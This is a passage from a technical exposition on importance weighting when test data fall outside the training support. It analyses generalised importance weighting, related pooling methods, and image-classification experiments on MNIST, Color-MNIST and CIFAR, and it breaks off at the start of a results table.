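| 1,000 | 17.5% ± 27 points | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 17.5% ± 8.7 points | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 17.5% ± 2.7 points | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 17.5% ± 0.9 points | 2.5% |

The error in the second column is due to chance and shrinks as 1/√n, while the error in the third is the missing 15 points, which more data does not reduce. Even when every test input can occur in training, convergence can be too slow to be useful. In the 100-dimensional bell-curve example, reaching an effective sample size of 1,000 would take about 1.8 billion examples.

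A training sample may not show whether an input is rare or absent in the training distribution. If none of 1,000 training photographs shows a night scene, the true share of night scenes could be zero or, with 95% confidence, anything up to about 0.3%. If none of 10,000 does, the limit falls to about 0.03%, but no finite sample would bring it to zero.

For both problems, collecting labelled data from the test distribution can require far fewer examples than collecting more training data. Collecting 1,000 night photographs takes about a million draws from a training distribution with 0.1% night scenes, but about 2,000 draws from the test distribution.

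## Correcting with labelled test data

A small labelled sample from the test distribution can supply the term that the reweighted objective omits. Generalised importance weighting (GIW) uses this sample as a validation set and splits it in two. Examples that resemble the training data determine the training weights, and the others are used directly for training.

### The GIW objective

A test example belongs to the covered part with probability α and to the uncovered part with probability 1 − α, so

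R(f) = α · E_te[ℓ | covered] + (1 − α) · E_te[ℓ | uncovered]

Training data contain nothing about the loss on the uncovered part, but they can supply the average on the covered part. Restrict the test distribution to the covered part and rescale it so that it adds up to one. Its density is then p_te / α on the covered part and zero elsewhere. The training distribution covers this restricted distribution by construction, so the weighting identity applies to it, with the weight

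w_c = (p_te / α) / p_tr = w / α

Substituting this into the test risk gives the GIW objective:

J_G(f) = α · E_tr[w_c · ℓ] + (1 − α) · E_te[ℓ | uncovered]

For the day-only training set, w = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so w_c = 1. The objective is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, which is the true test error. For the training set with 75% day and 25% fog photographs, w_c is 1.33 for day photographs and 0 for fog photographs. The covered average is 0.75 × 1.33 × 5% = 5%, as before, so the objective is still 17.5%.

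Since α · w_c = w, the covered term equals J(f). GIW adds the part of the risk that J leaves out, so J_G(f) = R(f) for every classifier, however the two supports overlap. If coverage holds, α = 1 and GIW is ordinary importance weighting. If the supports are disjoint, α = 0 and only the uncovered term remains, which amounts to training on labelled test data alone.

### A missing factor in the published formula

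In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Fang and colleagues write the covered term as α · E_tr[w · ℓ], with the ratio w = p_te / p_tr instead of w_c, and their slides contain the same formula. It multiplies the covered loss by α twice, so the total falls short of R(f) by (1 − α) · J(f). For the day-only training set, it gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 16.25% instead of 17.5%.

The slip is in one line of the proof. Fang and colleagues define a variable s that equals 1 on the training support and 0 on the uncovered part. The joint density of (x, y) and s = 1 is therefore p_te(x, y) on the training support. The conditional density given s = 1 is this divided by α, the probability that s = 1, but the proof uses p_te(x, y) without dividing by α.

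The missing factor can change which classifier has the lowest objective. Suppose classifier A mislabels 5% of day and 20% of night photographs, and classifier B mislabels 1% and 23%. B has the lower test error, 12% against 12.5%. The published formula gives 11.25% for A and 11.75% for B, because it gives day photographs too little weight.

Their algorithm avoids this error by matching the training data only to the covered validation examples. These examples follow the density p_te / α, so the estimated weights approach w_c. Constraining the weights to average one is wrong for w when coverage fails, but it is correct for w_c, since E_tr[w_c] = α / α = 1.

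### The algorithm

GIW first splits the validation set:

1. Train the network briefly on the training data. Fang and colleagues use 10 passes.
2. Run the training and validation images through the network and record the output of a late hidden layer. For MNIST, this is a list of 120 numbers per image.
3. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. It produces a score that is high near the training features and low elsewhere.
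4. Score every validation image. Count those above a threshold as covered and the rest as uncovered.
5. Estimate α as n_c / n_v, where n_c is the number of covered validation images and n_v the size of the whole validation set.

It then trains the network, repeating these steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch from the training set, one from the covered validation images and one from the uncovered validation images.
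2. Use DIW to weight the training losses so that they match the losses on the covered validation images.
3. Add the weighted training loss, multiplied by the estimate of α, to the plain loss on the uncovered images, multiplied by one minus that estimate.
4. Update the network on the sum.

Over the full samples, the objective is

(n_c / (n_v · n_tr)) · Σ ŵ_i ℓ_i + (1 / n_v) · Σ ℓ_j

where i runs over the n_tr training images and j over the uncovered validation images.

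The split also makes DIW safer. When the validation set included night photographs, matching losses gave hard day photographs a weight of 5, because their losses were closest to those of the night photographs. Once the split removes the night photographs, the day photographs in the two sets have the same losses, and every weight is 1.

In the formula, an uncovered validation image has weight 1/n_v and a training image has average weight n_c / (n_v · n_tr), so one uncovered image counts as much as n_tr / n_c average training images. In the MNIST experiment, the model classifies digits as odd or even. The training set contains only the digits 0 to 3, the test set contains all ten, and the validation set has two images of each digit. Eight validation images are covered and 12 are uncovered, so the estimate of α is 8/20 = 0.4, which is the true value. MNIST has 24,754 training images of the digits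 0 to 3. If all of them are used, one uncovered validation image counts as much as 24,754 / 8 ≈ 3,094 average training images.

The ratio is much lower for CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the network sorts images into 20 groups of five classes. The training set includes two classes from each group, up to 20,000 images in total, and covers 400 of the 1,000 validation images. One uncovered image then carries about as much weight as 50 training images.

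Because so much of the objective depends on the uncovered images, training data add little to the precision of the risk estimate. For a fixed classifier with error rates of 5% by day and 30% by night, the error rate on 20 randomly drawn validation photographs has a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points. GIW with unlimited day training photographs lowers this only to 7.8 points, since the night errors still come from about ten photographs. The training data are more useful for teaching the network features and the correct labels on the covered part.

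### Which splitting errors matter

The test risk can be split using any region A where the training density is positive, not only the whole training support. Reweighted training data can supply the loss inside A, and labelled test data supply the loss outside it, including the loss on any covered examples there. The two parts still sum to exactly R(f).

Counting covered validation images as uncovered therefore causes no bias. If half of the day photographs in the validation set end up in the uncovered group, the estimate of α falls to 0.25, and the objective is still 0.25 × 5% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The estimate does become less precise, because a few validation photographs replace many training photographs. If every validation image counts as uncovered, GIW reduces to training on the validation set alone.

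The opposite error, putting night photographs in the covered group, does cause bias. If half of the night photographs end up there, the estimate of α rises to 0.75. The training photographs are all day photographs with an average weight of one, so the objective is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% = 11.25%. If all the night photographs end up there, the objective is 5%, as with plain reweighting under the same constraint. This agrees with an experiment in which Fang and colleagues moved validation images to the wrong group at random and found this error more harmful than the reverse.

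It can even be better to treat rare inputs as uncovered. Suppose 10,000 training photographs include ten night scenes, each with a weight of 500, and half of 100 validation photographs show night scenes. If night scenes count as covered, ten training photographs determine half of the objective, whereas 50 validation photographs determine that half if they count as uncovered. A region is better treated as uncovered when the validation set has more examples of it than the training set, which happens when the weight w exceeds n_tr / n_v, the ratio of training to validation set size (100 in this example).

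### Detecting uncovered inputs

The one-class support vector machine uses only the training features. Its score for a feature vector z is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), each centred on a training feature z′. A cut-off on this score encloses a region around the training data, and a parameter ν limits the share of training points that may fall outside it. Fang and colleagues used scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* with its default ν of 0.5. Up to half of the training points may therefore fall outside the region, so it covers where training data are dense, which is narrower than the support.

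Fang and colleagues instead choose the cut-off from the scores of the validation images. On all three of their datasets, these scores formed two peaks that did not overlap, so any value between the peaks, such as 0.4, separated the groups. The estimates of α were also accurate. But each experiment removed whole digits, colours or object classes from training. Where unfamiliar inputs shade gradually into familiar ones, the peaks would merge, leaving no obvious cut-off.

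They set γ to 10,000, so two normalised feature vectors only 0.02 apart have a similarity of exp(−4), or about 0.02. A validation image therefore scores well only if some training images have almost the same features. But the features come from a network trained only on the training images. If a network trained on the digits 0 to 3 gave a 7 the same features as a 1, the 7 would count as covered, and no cut-off could separate it from the 1.

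A classifier trained to tell training inputs from test inputs uses both samples. If it outputs the probability that an input came from the training sample, Bayes' rule turns this into a density ratio:

p_tr(x) / p_te(x) = [P(training | x) / P(test | x)] · (n_te / n_tr)

Here n_te is the number of test inputs. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, used this method to divide variants of ImageNet, such as a collection of sketches, into images that could have come from ImageNet and images that could not. They chose the ratio because the density of images is hard to estimate directly. For each variant, they fine-tuned a large pre-trained image model to distinguish its images from 100,000 ImageNet images. They split the variant into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine, so that no classifier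 scored an image it had been trained on.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an image as out-of-support if the ratio of its training density to its test density was below 0.2, which means an importance weight above 5. This cut-off is a convention, and it places many rare but covered inputs in the out-of-support group. Applying it also requires accurate probabilities from the classifier that separates training images from test images. If the training sample is ten times as large as the test sample, a ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 that the image comes from training. Large networks are often overconfident, which pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so they rescaled the classifier's output on separate data and checked that the predicted and actual proportions agreed.

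In high dimensions, even a perfect classifier of this kind cannot distinguish test inputs that are rare in training from those that never occur there. Suppose the inputs in the earlier bell-curve example, with variance 1 in training and 1.5 in testing, have 1,000 independent dimensions. The squared length of an input then averages 1,000 in training and 1,500 in testing, with standard deviations of about 45 and 67. A threshold of 1,200 misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs from either distribution. A detector would therefore flag almost every test input as uncovered, even though both densities are positive everywhere. Whether the inputs are rare or absent hardly matters for training, since the effective sample size of any realistic training set would be close to zero.

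A small validation set may contain no uncovered inputs if they are rare in the test distribution. If 5% of test inputs are uncovered, a random validation set of 20 images contains none of them with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The estimate of α is then 1, and GIW becomes ordinary reweighting without any sign that uncovered inputs exist.

#### Missing pairs of input and label

The detector uses only inputs, but coverage under joint shift depends on pairs of input and label. Fang and colleagues chose inputs because a detector based on losses, which depend on the label, would be very difficult to train, and because they expect changes that affect the pairs but not the inputs to be very rare.

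In the clinic with no sick patients, every blood reading occurs in training, so the detector would count each sick patient in the validation set as covered and estimate α as 1. The uncovered term would disappear, and GIW would train only on healthy patients. GIW would fail for the same reason on a test problem in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, where Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues train a network to tell odd digits from even ones but swap the training labels of 0 and 2 with those of 1 and 3. All ten digits occur in training, but these four never have their test labels there, so about 40% of test pairs are uncovered. The correct weight for every training image of these four digits is zero. A detector that uses only the images would count all ten digits as covered, and GIW would have no correctly labelled examples of the four to train on directly.

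Fitting a separate detector to the training examples of each label would catch both cases. The detector for "even" would compare a validation image of a 0 only with training images labelled even, none of which show a 0. A detector for the label "sick" would have no training examples, so every sick patient would count as uncovered. However, each detector would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Pooling the samples instead of splitting them

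Relative weights offer a way to avoid the split. Suppose that a pool contains n_te labelled test examples and n_tr training examples, and let η = n_te / (n_te + n_tr). The density of the pool is p_η = η p_te + (1 − η) p_tr. It is positive wherever p_te is, so the pool covers the test distribution even if the training data do not. The relative weight is w_η = p_te / p_η, and the weighting identity gives

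E_pool[w_η · ℓ] = ∫ ℓ · (p_te / p_η) · p_η = R(f)

This is exact for every η above 0. With day-only training data and η = 0.5:

| | Share of pool | Relative weight | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 75% | 0.67 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Night | 25% | 2 | 30% | 15% |

The contributions add up to 17.5%. The same weights averaged over the training data alone give 0.67 × 5% = 3.3%, because no training photograph shows a night scene. Fang and colleagues tested a version of DIW with relative weights and attribute its lower accuracy to the fact that training never includes uncovered inputs, even though the weights are well defined for them.

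On uncovered examples, the relative weight reaches its maximum of 1/η, which is about 1,239 for MNIST, with 20 test images and 24,754 training images. Dividing by the size of the pool gives 1/20, exactly the weight GIW gives an uncovered image. A covered image has a relative weight of about 0.4, so one uncovered image counts as much as 3,095 covered ones, compared with 3,094 in GIW. The counts differ slightly because training on the pool includes the eight covered validation images, which GIW uses only to estimate weights and α.

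Pooling replaces the yes-or-no decision with a gradual one, since η · w_η is the probability that a pooled example came from the test sample. An uncovered example has probability 1, so if a classifier estimates 0.9, the weight is only 10% too low. Covered validation images are harder to weight correctly. Their true probability on MNIST is about 0.0003, but a flexible classifier might memorise all 20 validation images and give each a probability near 1. The covered ones would then have weights near 1,239 instead of 0.4, the training images would have weights near zero, and the method would reduce to training on the validation set. Scoring each image with a classifier trained on other images, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, prevents this memorisation, but with 20 validation images such a classifier has very little to learn from.

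### A weighted sum of test loss and reweighted training loss

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues use a simpler objective that also needs no split:

β · (average loss on test data) + (1 − β) · (weighted average loss on training data)

The method trains a binary classifier from two unlabelled samples with different, known proportions of positive examples. Ordinary labelled data are the special case in which the proportions are 100% and 0%. It estimates relative weights with a small network that shares its features with the classifier, and uses these weights only in the training loss.

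With the true weights w in place of relative weights, the objective equals

β · R(f) + (1 − β) · J(f) = J(f) + β · (1 − α) · E_te[ℓ | uncovered]

If coverage holds, the sum equals R(f) for any β. If it fails, the covered loss counts in full, but the uncovered loss is multiplied by β. For the day-only training set and β = 0.5, the original classifier from the earlier comparison has an objective of 2.5% + 7.5% = 10%. The alternative, which has the lower test error, has an objective of 9%, so the two are still ranked correctly. If β is below 0.3, the original has the lower objective.

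The pooled objective has nearly the same form. Written out, it is

η · E_te[w_η · ℓ] + (1 − η) · E_tr[w_η · ℓ]

so the weighted sum would become exact if β equalled η and the test losses also carried relative weights. Without those weights, β has to be far larger than the share of test data in the pool, and its best value depends on the problem. Kumagai and colleagues try seven values from 0 to 0.9 and keep the one with the lowest loss on a separate sample of 200 test examples. Their training includes only 100 to 300 examples from the test distribution, so choosing the settings takes about as much test data as the training does.

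In the support-shift experiments, the training data included two of the six test digits for MNIST, two of the six test classes for FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and four of the seven test classes for CIFAR-10. The weighted sum raised average accuracy over the same sum without weights by 0.9 points on MNIST and by less on the other two datasets. A small gain is plausible because weights on the training data cannot add the missing examples.

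Fang and colleagues use a weighted sum of this kind in one group of experiments, where some classes are rare in training and some inputs are absent from it. They use the whole validation set for both terms instead of splitting it, and set α to 0.5 on every dataset. The objective is then half the test loss plus half the training loss, with the training data matched to the whole validation set. For the day-only example, this gives 0.5 × 17.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 11.25%, compared with a test loss of 17.5%, so the guarantee J_G(f) = R(f) does not apply to those experiments.

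### What the validation set must provide

GIW uses data from the uncovered part instead of making an assumption about it, so its guarantee depends on how those data were collected. Fang and colleagues list three limitations.

The validation data must come from exactly the test distribution. If 20% of the validation set but 50% of the test set are night photographs, the estimate of α is 0.8 and the objective approaches 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, however large the validation set is. A validation set gathered in one city or one season can cause the same problem for a model used elsewhere. Full labels are not always necessary. *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*, an earlier method on which Kumagai and colleagues build, estimates weights from only positive and unlabelled examples, without assuming a type of shift.

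The validation set also must not be very small. The MNIST experiment used exactly two images of each digit, so no digit was missing. A random sample of 20 test images would lack at least one of the six uncovered digits 57% of the time. The network would have no example of that digit in either the training or the validation set, and the impossibility argument would apply to that digit again. Random sampling also makes the estimate of α less reliable, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for 20 images and a true value of 0.4.

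Finally, the uncovered images are used for both training and checking. A network that memorises its ten night photographs has no loss on them, so its GIW objective falls from 17.5% to 2.5%, the value that plain reweighting gave with no night photographs. On MNIST, random rotations, shifts and changes of scale make the 12 uncovered images harder to memorise, but the network is still trained on variants of the same 12 images throughout its 400 passes over the training data.

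Reliably estimating the error on the uncovered part requires many labelled test images that were not used in training. If a classifier correctly labelled all 12 of 12 new uncovered images, its true error rate on such images could still be as high as 22%, with 95% confidence.

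## Results on MNIST, Color-MNIST and CIFAR

The GIW objective equals the test risk when the split, α and the weights are all exact. In practice all three are estimated from small samples, so experiments are needed to determine whether GIW trains better classifiers than plain reweighting. Fang and colleagues found no existing benchmark with missing support, so they built three from familiar image datasets by leaving whole kinds of images out of the training set.

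### Three image tasks with missing training data

The first task is to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, with the digits 0 to 3 in training and all ten at test time. In a second version, the test digits are 2 to 9, so the training and test sets share only 2 and 3. This lowers α, the fraction of test data within the training support, from 0.4 to 0.25, and the training images of 0 and 1 have a true weight of zero.

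The task in Color-MNIST is to classify the digit. Every training digit is red, while the test digits are red, green and blue in equal shares, so α = 1/3.

On CIFAR-20, the training set contains two of the five classes in each group. For "large carnivores", it has bears and leopards, and the test set adds lions, tigers and wolves. The classes in some groups are much less alike. One of the two vehicle groups has lawn-mowers and rockets in training, and the test set adds streetcars, tanks and tractors.

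The digit tasks use a modified LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and CIFAR-20 uses the deeper ResNet-18. For the digit tasks, the validation set has two images of each test digit (20 in all, or 16 under partial overlap). For CIFAR-20, it has ten images from each of the 100 classes. Each reported accuracy is an average over the last ten passes through the training data across five trials.

Fang and colleagues compare GIW with eight other methods. Two are simple baselines, one trained from scratch on the validation images alone and the other trained on the training set and then on the validation images. Four are weighting methods: DIW, DIW with relative weights, Reweight and MW-Net. Reweight and MW-Net learn weights that lower the loss on the validation set. The other two methods, DANN and CCSA, come from domain adaptation. DANN uses no test labels, while CCSA (classification and contrastive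 semantic alignment) uses the labels of both sets to pull together the features of training and test images with the same label and push apart those with different labels.

| Method | Classifier trains on validation labels | MNIST | MNIST, partial overlap | Color-MNIST | CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images only | Yes | 78.9 | 79.9 | 31.2 | 28.6 |
| Training set, then validation images | Yes | 88.3 | 86.3 | 80.4 | 42.8 |
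| DIW | No | 80.5 | 75.1 | 39.5 | 55.8 |
| DIW with relative weights | No | 81.7 | 77.1 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| DANN | No | 87.2 | 82.9 | 64.3 | 58.1 |
| CCSA | Yes | 94.4 | 88.8 | 80.1 | 60.9 |
| GIW | Yes | 95.2 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 59.7 |

### Why the weighting methods stop where they do

On Color-MNIST, all four weighting methods score between 38.4% and 39.5%. A network that gets 99% of red digits right and guesses on the others would score 99/3 + 2 × 10/3 = 39.7%, so the weighting methods probably learned nothing about green and blue digits.

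If the background is black, the green and blue channels of every red training image are zero everywhere. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on these two channels always have zero gradient. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks them towards zero. A green digit then produces the same first-layer output as a blank image, and the network gives every green digit the same label. Multiplying the loss of a red image by an importance weight can't help, because the gradient for the green and blue weights is still zero. Fang and colleagues' pictures of the learned filters fit this explanation, since the weighting methods put most of their filter weights on the red channel, while GIW spread them over all three.

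GIW's 93.9% implies an accuracy of about 91% on green and blue digits, though its validation set is too small to include every digit in both colours. Ten digits in two new colours make 20 combinations, but only about 13 of the 20 validation images are green or blue, so at least a third of the combinations have no labelled example. The network must have learned the shapes mainly from the red digits and learned from the few green and blue ones that colour doesn't matter. The same kind of extrapolation succeeded in the matching version of the four-square problem.

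On MNIST, total accuracy again gives an estimate of accuracy on the unseen digits. If DIW classifies 99% of the digits 0 to 3 correctly, its total accuracy of 80.5% implies 68% on the digits 4 to 9, where guessing would give 50%. The same calculation for the partial-overlap version gives 67%, so the larger share of unseen digits is enough to explain DIW's fall from 80.5% to 75.1%. The corresponding estimates for GIW are 93% and 88%.

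Whether a digit is odd has nothing to do with its shape, so 68% accuracy on unseen digits is probably luck. A network that has learned 0 to 3 may treat a 7 like a 1, a 5 like a 3 and a 6 like a 0, which gives the right answer each time, but treating an 8 like a 3 gives the wrong one. Even with this luck, the training images contribute little. DIW is only 1.6 points better than a network trained on 20 validation images, and under partial overlap it is 4.8 points worse than one trained on 16.

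GIW's gains are smallest on CIFAR-20. It beats DIW by 3.9 points and DIW with relative weights by 1.7, although it trains on 600 labelled images from the missing classes, compared with 12 on MNIST. Unseen classes of photographs are easier to place than unseen digits, because a lion has more in common with a leopard than with most of the other groups. Missing classes therefore hurt the weighting methods less. Ten images per missing class are also few for a large network to learn from. CCSA beats GIW by 1.1 points. It compares each validation image with training images, so a small labelled set yields many pairs.

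When the test support is wider and nothing else changes, the true weight is constant, so any variation in the estimated weights is error. The relative-weight version of DIW did better than DIW on MNIST and CIFAR-20, so DIW probably made more of these errors.

### Label noise and class imbalance

Fang and colleagues then added a second shift on top of the missing support. In the label-noise runs, they changed 20% or 40% of the training labels to a random other class and kept the validation labels clean. In the imbalance runs, they made half of the classes 10 or 100 times rarer in training than the other half. These runs also used the version of GIW that has no split and fixes α at 0.5.

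| Task | Added shift | DIW | Training set, then validation images | CCSA | GIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% noise | 80.1 | 86.3 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| MNIST | 40% noise | 79.0 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| MNIST | Imbalance 10 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| MNIST | Imbalance 100 | 78.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Color-MNIST | 20% noise | 38.0 | 60.2 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Color-MNIST | 40% noise | 39.0 | 57.1 | 80.3 | 90.1 |
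| Color-MNIST | Imbalance 10 | 39.2 | 87.6 | 67.4 | 94.4 |
| Color-MNIST | Imbalance 100 | 37.0 | 79.7 | 64.2 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-20 | 20% noise | 48.7 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-20 | 40% noise | 43.2 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-20 | Imbalance 10 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 46.2 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-20 | Imbalance 100 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 40.3 |

GIW has the highest accuracy in all twelve rows, even when compared with the methods that the table leaves out. On MNIST and Color-MNIST, DIW's accuracy barely changes with the noise, because the missing digits or colours limit it far more. On CIFAR-20 with an imbalance of 100, DIW is less accurate than a network trained on the validation images alone, which reaches 28.5%.

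The domain-adaptation methods lose the most accuracy under the added shift. CCSA loses 22 points on MNIST when the odd digits become 100 times rarer in training. DANN scores 49.3% there in every trial, about what a network would score by labeling every digit even. In the partial-overlap version, it scores 50.1% in every trial. With partial overlap and an added shift, GIW's scores range from 87.1% to 91.4%, and DIW's range from 72.1% to 76.0%.

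Reweight scored higher on MNIST with noisy training labels than with clean ones, although wrong labels should not help a classifier. Its accuracy was 82.0% with clean labels, 89.3% with 20% noise and 84.7% with 40%. With clean labels, no choice of positive weights can change which label the training data support for any kind of image. Noise adds images with the opposite label, such as a 3 labelled "even", and Reweight may have emphasised those that resemble unseen digits such as 8. Fang and colleagues do not explain the result, and this explanation is untested.

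### Splitting errors and sample sizes

Fang and colleagues tested how much GIW depends on its split by moving a random share of the validation images into the wrong group. They used MNIST with 20% label noise.

| Share of the group moved | Uncovered images treated as covered | Covered images treated as uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| 50% | 89.0 | 94.0 |
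| 70% | 86.8 | 93.6 |

The uncovered group has 12 images, two for each of the digits 4 to 9. Moving 70% of them leaves about four, so at least two of the six missing digits no longer have a labelled example in training. The estimate of α also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8. GIW still stays 6.7 points above DIW, so a few labelled images of missing digits help more than any weighting of the other images.

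Moving covered images into the uncovered group causes no bias and, in these experiments, lowers accuracy only slightly. The drop is larger with 40% label noise, where moving 70% of the covered images lowers accuracy from 93.7% to 90.5%. Only two or three covered images then remain for estimating the weights, and the weights must filter out more wrong labels.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 10,000 to 20,000, and no method's accuracy changed much. A network learns nothing new about the digits 4 to 9 from more images of 0 to 3. Raising the number of validation images from 10 to 20, however, improved GIW. A version of GIW that matched the outputs of a hidden layer did worse than the standard version, which matches losses.

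### Separating the effect of labels from the effect of weights

GIW's split gives it different weights from the four weighting methods, and GIW also trains its classifier on labelled test images. Comparing it with any of them therefore does not show which difference produced the gain.

In the runs with wider test support and no added shift, the correct weight for every training image is exactly one once the uncovered images are removed from the covered group. On MNIST, GIW with perfect weights would then minimise 0.4 times the ordinary training loss plus 0.6 times the loss on 12 labelled images. This objective requires no density ratio, so the 14.6-point gap between DIW and GIW must come mostly from the 12 images, plus whatever DIW loses by estimating uneven weights.

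Fang and colleagues don't include the obvious control, which is to train on both sets together and count the validation images more heavily, without estimating any weights. They also don't report ordinary training without weights. Their closest baseline trains on the two sets one after the other. On CIFAR-20 it reaches 42.8%, compared with 55.8% for DIW, probably because the network loses much of what it learned from the large set while it fits 1,000 images. A network that trains on both sets at once would not have this problem.

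GIW has no split in the imbalance runs. On Color-MNIST with an imbalance of 10, it scores 94.4%, slightly above the 93.9% it scores with the split and no imbalance. The two runs are not strictly comparable, because weight decay was 200 times smaller in the imbalance runs, which by itself would help to preserve the green and blue channels. But GIW still beats DIW on this task without the split.

Weights should matter most when labels are noisy, because a network that trains on all the labels equally will eventually fit the wrong ones. GIW's lead over CCSA on MNIST grows from 0.8 points with clean labels to 3.9 points with 40% noise, which is consistent with the weights being useful. But this comparison also lacks an unweighted baseline. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) released code that runs the Color-MNIST task, and adding the baseline to it would take little work.

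### Weighted and unweighted pooling

Kumagai and colleagues propose a weighted sum of test loss and reweighted training loss in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*. As a control, one of their baselines uses the same sum, network and method of choosing settings, but fixes every importance weight at one.

Their support shifts follow a construction from *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*. On MNIST, the network again separates odd from even digits, but it trains on the digits 0 to 5 and is tested on 4 to 9. On FashionMNIST it separates upper garments from other items, and on CIFAR-10 animals from vehicles. The training data (5,000 examples) and the test data used for training (100 to 300) each consist of two samples with different proportions of positive examples, such as 80% and 20%. With those proportions,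 treating the first sample as positive and the second as negative would mislabel 20% of the examples. The hardest setting corresponds to 40%. Accuracies are therefore lower than in Fang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Each figure below averages nine combinations of sample size and label quality, with ten runs each.

| Dataset | Shift | Test data only | Training data only | Both, unweighted | Both, weighted |
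|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Missing classes | 74.2 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| FashionMNIST | Missing classes | 95.3 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Missing classes | 69.3 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| MNIST | Swapped labels | 73.3 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 72.1 |
| FashionMNIST | Swapped labels | 89.3 | 72.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swapped labels | 68.6 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 71.3 |

In Kumagai and colleagues' original comparison with missing classes, the weights added less than one point of accuracy on every dataset. When they repeated it with clean labels on the test data, the weights added 0.4 points on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. With 12,000 training examples instead of 5,000, the weights added 1.1 points on FashionMNIST but lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Across all nine comparisons, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +1.1 points.

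Labelled test data help much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, adding a small test sample to the training data without any weights raises accuracy from 58.8% to 73.9%, and the test sample alone does about as well. On CIFAR-10, the training data alone reach 82.6%, which is higher than the test sample alone. Adding the test sample barely helps there, because a network that can tell cats, dogs and deer from cars and ships can also recognise a horse as an animal.

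The 58.8% accuracy on MNIST with training data alone also supports the view that the 68% on unseen digits in Fang and colleagues' experiments was luck. Two of the six test digits also occur in training. If the network classifies 80% of the images of those two digits correctly, its accuracy on the four unseen digits is about 48%, which is no better than guessing. The unseen digits here include 9, which can look like a 4, an even digit in the training set.

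Weights help more on MNIST with swapped labels, where they add 2.9 points because the method can partly discard the wrongly labelled images. Training on the test data alone is still 1.2 points better, so the wrongly labelled images still hurt more than the correctly labelled ones help.

These experiments are the nearest available control, although they do not test GIW. They use smaller networks, no split and, in most settings, at least five times as many labelled test images as Fang and colleagues' digit tasks. Still, they suggest that simply pooling the data without weights would have closed most of the gap between DIW and GIW wherever missing support was the only problem.

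### Generated images with adjustable overlap

Removing classes allows only a few levels of overlap between training and test data. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) vary the overlap gradually by generating images with a diffusion model, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The model they use always produces the same image from the same code. Training images come from codes in one region and test images from codes in another, so the two regions determine the overlap. Friedman and Chowers made such datasets in the style of CIFAR-10 and of ten ImageNet classes.

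In their "overlap" design, the training and test regions are each half of a sphere, and turning the test half away from the training half increases the shift. They measure the shift as the fraction of the test region that lies outside the training region. For half-spheres whose poles are 30° apart, this fraction is 30/180, or one sixth.

Every classifier tested lost accuracy as the shift grew, although the shifted images still look like ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Training a ResNet20 on twice as many images from the same half-sphere did not reduce its drop in accuracy, but training it on images from the entire latent space eliminated the drop. Randomly distorting the training images helped all the models, but a drop of about 10% remained. Convolutional networks lost less accuracy than the other architectures. Across models, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average distance from a test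 image to its nearest training image increased.

The half-spheres overlap much less in probability than in area. A code for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Each training code is the point halfway between a random direction and the pole of the training half-sphere, so nearly all training codes lie within two degrees of 45° from that pole. If the test pole is 30° away, the test codes lie about 52° from the training pole, where there are essentially no training codes. Five sixths of the test region counts as covered, yet a realistic training sample would contain nothing close to a typical test code. As with the bell curves in 1,000 dimensions, this formal coverage has no practical value, and doubling the sample should not be expected to help.

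The network that lost no accuracy was trained on images whose codes were drawn at random from the whole sphere. These codes lie about 90° from any given pole, so they are no closer to the test codes than the half-sphere codes were. The network's robustness probably came instead from the variety of its training images. All images from one half-sphere share the component of the code that points towards its pole, and training does not teach a network to ignore a feature that never varies.

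### Unseen subclasses in larger datasets

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) extends the CIFAR-20 design to larger datasets. The networks learn broad classes from some of their subclasses, and the test data include others. Training uses no importance weights and no test data. The paper reports accuracy separately for seen and unseen subclasses, so the results show how far ordinary training generalizes beyond its support. The table gives the results for ResNet-18. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are groupings of ImageNet classes, and iNaturalist is a collection of wildlife photographs with biological orders as the broad classes and species as the subclasses.

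| Dataset | Broad classes | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Accuracy on seen | Accuracy on unseen |
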